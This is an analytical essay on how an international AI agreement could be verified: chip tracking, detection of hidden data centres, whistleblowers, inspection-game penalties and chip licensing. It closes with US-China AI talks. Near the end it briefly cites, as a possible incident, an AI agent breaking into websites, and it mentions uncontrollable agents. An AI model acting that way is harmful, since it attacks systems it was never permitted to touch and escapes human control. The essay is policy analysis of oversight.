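Lawmakers in Washington have focused on where chips are rather than what they do. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. A House of Representatives committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly objects that predictable audits would give a smuggler time to move the chips.

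In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

The industry's main trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing. Nvidia provided better evidence at the end of November, when it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report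 the chips' location for American audits.

One way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a server at a known position. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, and several servers can narrow the area further. The answer must carry the chip's secret signature, since otherwise a different machine could send it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that this method of location was the cheapest of the options in the bill.

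Inspectors could use such checks to verify the number of chips listed in a compute account. The checks would not show what the chips were computing, and a host could end them by disconnecting the chips. The inspecting body would then know which chips had stopped responding and where they had last been.

### Trusting the monitoring devices

In 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia firmly denied that they could. The American bill doesn't require a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea, but a foreign buyer cannot tell from the bill's text whether a chip contains one.

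Other hosts could raise the same objection to taps and sensors, and could cite American spying through UN inspections in Iraq as a precedent. A compromised tap could copy a model's weights, and one that also controlled the chips' connections could shut down the data centre. Even without such abuse, a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that Washington and Moscow accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

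They propose that both sides use the same simple, published design for the devices and perhaps develop it together. Each side could watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. To check a chip, engineers would strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. The host could also limit how much data a device sends out. Tamper-evident cases would let inspectors see whether the host had opened a device. New START handled a similar problem on a small scale by letting inspectors test the satellite receivers that the host supplied.

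Joint vetting is much more realistic for a current sensor than for an AI chip. A sensor has few parts and one task, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a design that Nvidia wants to keep secret. This is a strong reason to begin with external devices, even though a chip's own records would be more precise.

Publishing a design also helps a host look for ways to defeat it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might keep some of their methods confidential, but a host that fears espionage will object most to the parts it can't examine. Vetting gives an unwilling host another chance to delay. Unless the two sides have agreed on a deadline and on who settles disputes, a host could spend as long studying a circuit board as Sudan spent holding UN equipment in customs.

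## Undeclared AI data centres: finding them without the host's help

Sensors and taps in a declared data centre can't detect a second one that the host has kept secret. To find a hidden site, an inspecting body needs evidence the host can't easily cut off. Satellites pass overhead without permission, chip makers in other countries keep their own records, and people who worked on a secret project may leave and talk about it. Searching a building or interviewing its staff, however, normally requires the host's consent.

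### What satellites show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines sites that can draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). Many of these cover tens or hundreds of football fields, and much of their equipment stands outdoors, including substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with large round fans. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site uses. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, this method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

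Images can also show that a company's claims are wrong. On 21 April 2025 the construction firm Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Satellite images showed that the foundations were still unfinished that month and that the steelwork was nearing completion only around August. Khazna may, however, have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus by April 2025. The company had been offered permits for 15, and began removing the others after residents complained.

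In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. A huge flat-roofed building may be a warehouse, particularly if it has loading bays and no cooling equipment. Thermal images can help show that a building is giving off heat, but many factories give off heat too. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images, including infrared ones, as only a supplement to other evidence, because a determined host could hide a site from satellites. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but a state can close its airspace.

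### How small a site can be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detection gets harder as sites shrink. It measures size in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column of the table below is a separate calculation. It uses the same assumptions as the compute account for a declared data centre, which are that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of full speed on average.

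| H100 equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Innocent sites that look similar | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size, but many factories use as much power | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | 8 years |

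A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 100 H100 equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The limit of about 10,000 H100 equivalents rests mainly on one public test. Software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents could escape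 detection if the host deliberately concealed it.

Electricity records are a second way to search, because AI data centres tend to draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, few enough to check individually. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre is hard to distinguish from a business with a lot of refrigeration.

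The host also has more control over these records than over satellite images, because it can stop its electricity suppliers from disclosing them. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

Other signals are weaker still. Chips that train a model exchange most of their data inside the building, so monitoring internet traffic outside would reveal little of it. Vibration sensors might detect the cooling machinery of an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, which makes them more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

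### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres. Several small sites can increasingly train one model together, so inspectors who look only for very large buildings could miss the project. Chips are also easier to follow from the start because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips.

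How independent these records are depends on who the host is. China could order its own chip maker, SMIC, to withhold its records, but not TSMC or ASML. The United States could give Nvidia the same order, although TSMC would still know how many chips it had made for Nvidia.

Public tracking identifies the owners of most leading AI chips but the locations of far fewer. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has about 20.2 million of these chips, and researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total.

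Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. If each were equivalent to an H100, that would be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each. Most of these chips may be doing ordinary work for businesses that have never published a list of their equipment so, as with Iraq's weapons, a gap in the records does not prove that anyone is hiding them.

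Smuggling makes sales records less reliable because the first buyer may secretly pass the chips on. American export controls have not kept all advanced chips out of China. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, has estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion of *additional research for plan a*, a post by the group.

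That would be a very large secret project, but the number comes from a model of a future scenario and does not measure actual smuggling. It also leaves out the chance that someone would discover the project later. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

An agreement could require manufacturers to register every new chip and report where it went. Inspectors would still have to find the chips sold before the agreement began. If the tracking worked, they would need to do this only once, because a hidden site could no longer get new chips.

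### What happens when less compute is enough

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and sorted their measures into three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden capacity. The proposals have most to offer on the first task. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity will become impossible before the other two tasks do, as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. Inspectors can keep monitoring the chips they already monitor, even if a violation takes only a few of them, but a hidden site that needs less compute can be small enough to look like a hotel or a supermarket from outside.

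Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations because only runs that large can produce a dangerous model. A hidden site with 1,000 H100 equivalents would need more than nine months to exceed the limit. If better methods made 10²⁴ operations enough, the same site could train a dangerous model in 29 days, and 100 chips in a shipping container could train one in nine and a half months. Spreading the training over several sites would make detection even harder, because each site could be smaller.

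Some proposals set limits far below what satellites could enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to delay AI that far surpasses human abilities, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor groups of about 16 H100 chips or more. No satellite could pick out 16 chips in an office building, so inspectors would have to rely on declarations, chip records and what people tell them.

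Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about hidden sites is convincing, but their confidence about known sites depends on the host's cooperation. They assume that inspectors keep physical access to the chips and that the authorities can shut down any chips whose work inspectors can't verify. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If a host barred inspectors from its declared data centres, the inspectors would immediately lose most of their control over those sites, whatever the compute limit.

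Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability. They would use inspection to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or research into more efficient methods, at considerable cost.

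### Checking limits on research

Research is even harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model usually takes much more compute, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting it.

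Scher's catalogue contains 28 possible mechanisms for checking a ban on such research. Eight concern secret projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher says that five are not verification in the usual sense. One is for leaders to announce publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders.

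If the host refused to cooperate, most of the 17 mechanisms for declared organisations and chips would end. The host could remove resident auditors, automated code reviews and monitoring software on researchers' work devices, for example. A few mechanisms might continue, because companies abroad that supply chip design software could still report suspicious use, and outsiders could test any model the host released. An unexplained jump in a model's abilities might suggest that banned research had continued, but nobody can yet predict those abilities accurately enough to treat such a jump as proof.

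While the host cooperates, checks at known sites can help expose hidden ones. A secret team with few chips might develop a new training method and then want to use it in a much larger, known data centre. If inspectors reviewed the training code there, they might recognise a method that no permitted project had developed. A team with enough chips of its own could avoid this check.

Scher also proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host has helped to choose. As a precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse, but no state has ever requested such an inspection. Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors either, yet it kept them waiting at gates, so a warrant would help most where the police were willing to enforce it.

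### People who know about the project

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective way to find secret projects. Training a large model has usually involved many people. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Builders, cooling technicians, accountants and chip suppliers may also know that a site exists. Someone who only installed chillers could report an unusual building without knowing anything about AI.

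The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each has a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, and that each decides independently. With 287 people, the chance of at least one report would be:

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 0.94

With 20 people, it would be only 18 percent. A host that expects informers therefore has a strong reason to keep the group small.

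Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and follow payments without the host's permission. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to states, because an international agency that spied on its members would expose them to new risks. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weaker intelligence services might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to know if the other was cheating. But a government may refuse to reveal how it knows something, which makes its claim hard to check. Even detailed intelligence can mislead badly, as Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq showed.

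Interviews depend more on the host. Inspectors can question many employees separately and look for contradictions, but they need the host to make those employees available. They do not need the host's permission to interview someone who has left the country, although that person's information may soon be out of date. Polygraphs would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening employees. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

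### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

An employee who wants to report a secret data centre needs a way to do so without being caught. Ordinary encryption may not help if the employer can see the screen. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspecting body. If everyone went and stayed for the same length of time, the host could not easily tell who had reported something. The employees could also check the host's declarations about their own work and point out anything false. This is a good arrangement, but a host that stopped cooperating could stop sending people.

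After that, a whistleblower would need an anonymous channel or a way out of the country. Scher recommends offering asylum to the whistleblower's family as well, which is probably essential when the host is a repressive state. He also cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects with their help and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An inspecting body might never collect a fine from a state, so its members would have to set aside money for rewards in advance.

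Large rewards can also encourage false accusations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only after someone has confirmed the report independently. That is sensible, but a truthful whistleblower may wait years if the host won't let anyone inspect the building.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is optimistic that people would come forward, because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI, and some of those people would be in a position to report violations. But a host could pick staff who believed the project was necessary for their country's survival, watch them closely and tell each one only what they needed to know. It could also manage with fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

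Fear may keep staff quiet even if they aren't loyal to the host. The long sentences that Russian-backed courts gave the OSCE's Ukrainian staff show how easily a hostile government can treat sharing information as treason or espionage. Even if someone eventually talks, inspectors can't plan around it. Hussein Kamel, for example, left Iraq more than four years after inspections began. If a whistleblower programme receives no reports, there may be no secret project, or the host may have kept its staff loyal or frightened.

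### How much the layers add up to

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" verification layers: chip records, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Combining several can make detection much more likely, but the benefit depends on how many still work if the host refuses to cooperate.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose an inspecting body has three layers that need the host's cooperation, each with a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation. It also has two that work from outside, each with a 30 percent chance. A violation escapes only if all five layers miss it, so the chance of detecting it is:

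1 − 0.4³ × 0.7² ≈ 0.97

If the host refuses access and the first three layers stop working, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.7² = 0.51

This calculation assumes that a miss by one layer does not make a miss by another more likely. In practice it often would, because a small, isolated site is both harder to see from space and known to fewer people. If the two outside layers always missed the same violations, having both would be no better than having one, and the chance of detection after a refusal would be 30 percent. If they never detected the same violation, it would be 60 percent. Intelligence agencies can improve the odds by sharing information, for example by using an informer's tip to decide where to point a satellite.

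The 97 percent figure also assumes that all five layers could detect the violation. If the three host-dependent layers were chip records, network taps and current sensors in declared data centres, they would probably miss a project that ran entirely on hidden chips. The chance of finding that project would be about 51 percent, even if the host cooperated fully everywhere else.

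## What refusing an inspection should cost

In the five-layer verification example, a host that shut inspectors out cut the chance of detection from 97 percent to 51 percent. Scher and Thiergart conclude that checking an AI agreement will require some participation by the monitored country, so better equipment can't fully solve this problem. But other governments can decide the consequences of a refusal, preferably before anyone refuses.

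### Why detection alone does not deter

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an international agreement discourages reckless AI development if breaking it leaves a party worse off than keeping it. Detection helps only if a penalty follows. The example below uses invented numbers to show how detection and penalties work together.

Suppose a host gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if inspectors catch it, which they do half the time. It expects to lose 20 in penalties, so cheating leaves it worse off than complying:

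10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10

If the penalty were only 8, the host would cheat even if it knew that inspectors would catch it.

Now suppose the host can refuse inspection at a cost of 5, and nobody can detect the violation from outside. It will cheat and refuse:

10 − 5 = 5

To deter a cheating host from refusing an inspection, the penalty for refusal must exceed 10, the whole gain from cheating. If a violation can't be proven without an inspection, raising the penalty for a proven violation from 40 to 400 would only give the host a stronger reason to keep inspectors out. Outside evidence lowers the penalty needed for refusal. If satellites and informers still exposed one violation in ten, the host would expect to lose 4 from the original penalty of 40, and the penalty for refusal would have to be only slightly more than 6.

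Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the Cold War. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces these "inspection games" to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 on monitoring arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the simplest game, the host chooses whether to violate and the inspector chooses whether to inspect. If the inspector always came, the host would comply and the visits would seem a waste. If the inspector then stopped coming, the host would violate. Both therefore do best by choosing at random, with fixed probabilities. If each inspection catches half of all violations, the host in the example breaks even when the inspector comes half the time:

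10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 0

An inspector can do better by announcing those probabilities in advance and committing to them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that the host will then obey the rules for as long as any inspections remain. In the simplest game, however, the host cannot refuse entry. If the host can also violate the rules and refuse entry, the inspector's commitment deters violations only if refusal also has severe enough consequences.

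False accusations also weaken deterrence. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games in which inspectors sometimes miss violations and sometimes raise false alarms. If inspectors in the example mistakenly penalised 30 percent of compliant hosts, a compliant host would expect to lose 12 and a cheating host only 10, so cheating would become the better choice.

A penalty also deters less if it comes late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose whether to pause or advance an AI programme until a public review date. If one breaks out before the other can respond, the model allows no later punishment. In the example above, if 60 percent of findings came too late for anyone to impose the penalty, a cheating host would expect to lose only 8, less than it gained. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues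 that near-real-time checks would help, because a state would then have to complete any decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours. A response to refusal has to be quick for the same reason. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report this to the Security Council until September 2026. Such a delay would be far too long for a response to a one-month training run.

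However, governments can't make the terms as harsh as they like. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country will accept the burdens of verification only up to what it gains from cooperating rather than racing without restraint. A government that expected frequent false alarms and heavy penalties might prefer not to sign.

### What a refusal proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much a refusal should raise suspicion. Again with invented numbers, imagine 100 hosts, of which 20 are violating an agreement. If 90 percent of violators and 30 percent of compliant hosts refuse inspection, the inspecting body will receive refusals from 18 violators and 24 compliant hosts. The chance that a host is violating, given that it has refused, is:

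(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The refusal more than doubles the probability of guilt from the original 20 percent, but most hosts that refuse are still innocent. Governments that took Iraq's obstruction as proof of hidden weapons overlooked its many other reasons for obstructing.

A compliant AI developer might refuse because it fears losing its model weights or training methods. Suppose that managed access and trusted clusters protected secrets so well that only 5 percent of compliant hosts still refused. Then 18 violators and four compliant hosts would refuse, and the chance of a violation would rise to 82 percent:

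(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

Protecting the host's secrets is worth the effort even if the inspecting body cares only about catching violators, because it removes the most common innocent explanation for refusing an inspection.

Independent evidence can have the same effect. If chip records or an informer had already raised the chance of a violation to 60 percent, a refusal would raise it to 82 percent, even at the original refusal rates. In North Korea, the IAEA's samples had provided such evidence before the refusal of 1993. But if the chance was 2 percent beforehand, a refusal would raise it to only 27 percent, even with good protection of secrets.

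These rates would change as hosts learned how others interpreted a refusal. Some violators would admit inspectors and rely on hiding the evidence. If only half of violators refused, the 82 percent would fall to 71. But a known penalty for refusing would discourage compliant hosts from turning inspectors away over minor inconveniences, so the remaining refusals would be stronger evidence.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways for an agreement to handle this uncertainty. It could presume that any host refusing to cooperate has broken the main rule, as has happened in nuclear non-proliferation, or it could define refusal as a procedural breach. The second is safer, because a 43 percent chance of a secret training run is a poor basis for punishing a host as if it had carried one out, while proving that the host refused to let inspectors in requires no such estimate.

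The agreement would still have to define refusal carefully. Iraq and Sudan did much of their obstructing through short delays, visas and customs, so the definition should cover a missed deadline as well as an open "no". It should also excuse a real emergency, such as a fire, if the host lets inspectors seal the exits or watch the site until they can enter.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

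Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets part of the response in advance. If one member requests a challenge inspection of a site in another, the OPCW's director-general must pass the request to the host at least 12 hours before the team is due to land. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against the inspection, for example because they consider the request frivolous or abusive. The Council's deliberations do not delay the team.

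A host with a few powerful friends therefore can't block the inspection, just as Russia and China couldn't stop UN sanctions on Iran from returning in 2025. The test-ban treaty is weaker here because its Executive Council must approve an inspection before it begins.

No government has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. This is probably partly because the convention offers less confrontational options. A member can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation, and if its doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members. A challenge is a public accusation, and the accuser has to name a site, which may expose an informer or reveal what its satellites can detect. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has moved the evidence, the accuser looks reckless. The accused government may also respond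 with its own challenge.

Each year without a challenge probably makes the first one a bigger political step. The power to demand one may still have deterred some violations, but there is no good way to measure how many. Only the decision to send inspectors is automatic, so if the host refused them entry, other governments would have to agree on a penalty afterwards.

Challenge inspections appear in six of the eight sets of AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. An AI agreement would do better to combine them with a yearly quota of ordinary short-notice visits, like New START's. A quota visit doesn't imply that the host is suspected of anything, and a host that has already admitted ten routine teams finds it harder to explain why it can't admit another.

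### Suspending the supply of chips

Cutting off AI chips is a natural penalty for refusal because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and normally deny transfers to anywhere else. As a last resort, governments could halt production. If a host missed the deadline for admitting inspectors, the governments of the supplying countries could stop deliveries to it until the inspectors had done their work. Unlike the export ban on Iraq, a suspension tied to a single inspection would reward partial cooperation.

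Threatening to suspend chip deliveries works best against a host that needs more chips soon, but it doesn't stop the host from using the chips it already has. A host with 10,000 H100 equivalents could finish a prohibited run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, before it missed a monthly delivery. Suspension would hurt more over several years, as the host's chips wore out and its rivals bought newer ones.

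The United States already uses chip supply as leverage. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restrictions cover Chinese organisations that rent computing power in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence.

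These controls leave the United States with less to threaten China with if it later refuses an inspection. A government loses little by refusing if it can't buy the best chips anyway, so the United States might have to offer access to better chips in return for inspections, and continue it only as long as China keeps allowing them. Even this might not be enough, because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as they try to build their own chip industry, though he also thinks they are many years behind.

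China has no comparable way to cut off American chips. Under New START, either side could close its bases in response to a refusal, but here Washington would hold most of the leverage. Beijing would probably want a different penalty for an American refusal, such as ending American access to Chinese data centres or letting China resume training that the agreement had limited.

### Chips that need renewed permission

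A penalty could also apply to chips the host already has, if they were built to stop working without regular permission. Koopmanschap and Barten list "offline licensing" in three of the eight proposals and remote kill-switches in four. Under offline licensing, a chip's built-in software would accept a signed licence for a set period or number of operations. The chip would count down as it worked and stop when the licence ran out, until someone supplied another. It would not need a constant internet connection.

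Licensing has an important advantage over a kill-switch. A host can block a shutdown signal by disconnecting its chips, but it can't get a missing licence that way. If the host refused an inspection, the other parties would not sign its next licence.

The licence has to be short. With a 30-day licence, a host could refuse an inspection on the first day and still complete the 29-day run described above. A site with 100,000 chips could do the same work in about three days. A limit on the number of operations would therefore work better than a time limit, because a large site would use up its allowance sooner.

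Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The same safeguard could apply to licences. If any three of five key holders could renew a licence, no single government could shut down the host's chips. But three rival key holders could still do so by refusing together, and a host that held a key could keep renewing its own licences with the help of two allies. The choice of key holders would therefore be highly contentious.

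Sharing the decision would also reduce the danger of accidents. If each key holder had a 1 percent chance of failing to sign on time, and all five had to sign, the chips would stop by mistake about 5 percent of the time:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

With weekly renewals, that is more than twice a year. If three signatures were enough, a renewal would fail only if at least three key holders failed together, which would happen about once in 100,000 renewals. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a fault in software that all five used could stop every chip at once.

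### Coercion, military use and existing chips

The most serious objection is that a country whose hospitals, banks and power companies rely on AI would be giving other governments a way to disrupt all of them. Those governments might invent suspicions to force concessions on trade or territory. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification can centralise power and information. An agreement could limit the danger by making missed inspections the only reason for withholding a licence, and by allowing the host a quick appeal. These limits would help in a dispute over one inspection, but they would offer little protection if relations broke down completely, because the same governments would still control the licences.

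Armed forces would object even more strongly. No major power is likely to let its air defences depend on a rival's approval, and a sudden shutdown in a crisis could look like the start of an attack. An agreement could exempt military chips, but then a prohibited project could move to a military site, where inspectors have always had the most trouble getting in. A narrower exemption would be more credible. Chips that run finished models could keep working without a licence if their connections to the rest of the data centre were too slow for large training runs. The host would lose the ability to train new models but keep the systems it already used. Inspectors would have to confirm that the connections were slow before any dispute, since they could not do so after a refusal.

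Most existing chips are a practical obstacle because they have no licensing system that could withstand a determined government. Replacing millions of them would be extremely expensive, and a host that has a chip can spend months looking for a way around its software. Engineers could fit existing chips with FlexHEG processors, which Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting with an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Koopmanschap and Barten would put all chips in monitored facilities, where someone could cut the power from a single point. Both solutions require finding the chips first, and the second works only if someone other than the host controls the power switch.

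Suspending deliveries is much closer to being practical than licensing, and easier to reverse after a mistake. Over the next few years, governments could more plausibly define refusal as a breach, set a deadline for admitting inspectors and agree to suspend deliveries in response. Licensing could begin with new chips for the largest training centres, where the danger is greatest and fewer essential services would depend on the chips.

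### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no inspections or penalties. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, after Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

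Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for warning each other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has said the talks could also cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

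In November, American officials gave different impressions of how far the talks had got. Bessent said the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but there was nothing to announce, IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reports. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

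Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

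The two governments exchanged views on AI in November, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the formal round of the dialogue took place. There is no public sign that they discussed inspecting each other's data centres. Sharing methods for testing models might eventually help them agree on what inspectors should look for. But the incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own failures, and neither has announced any consequence for staying silent.
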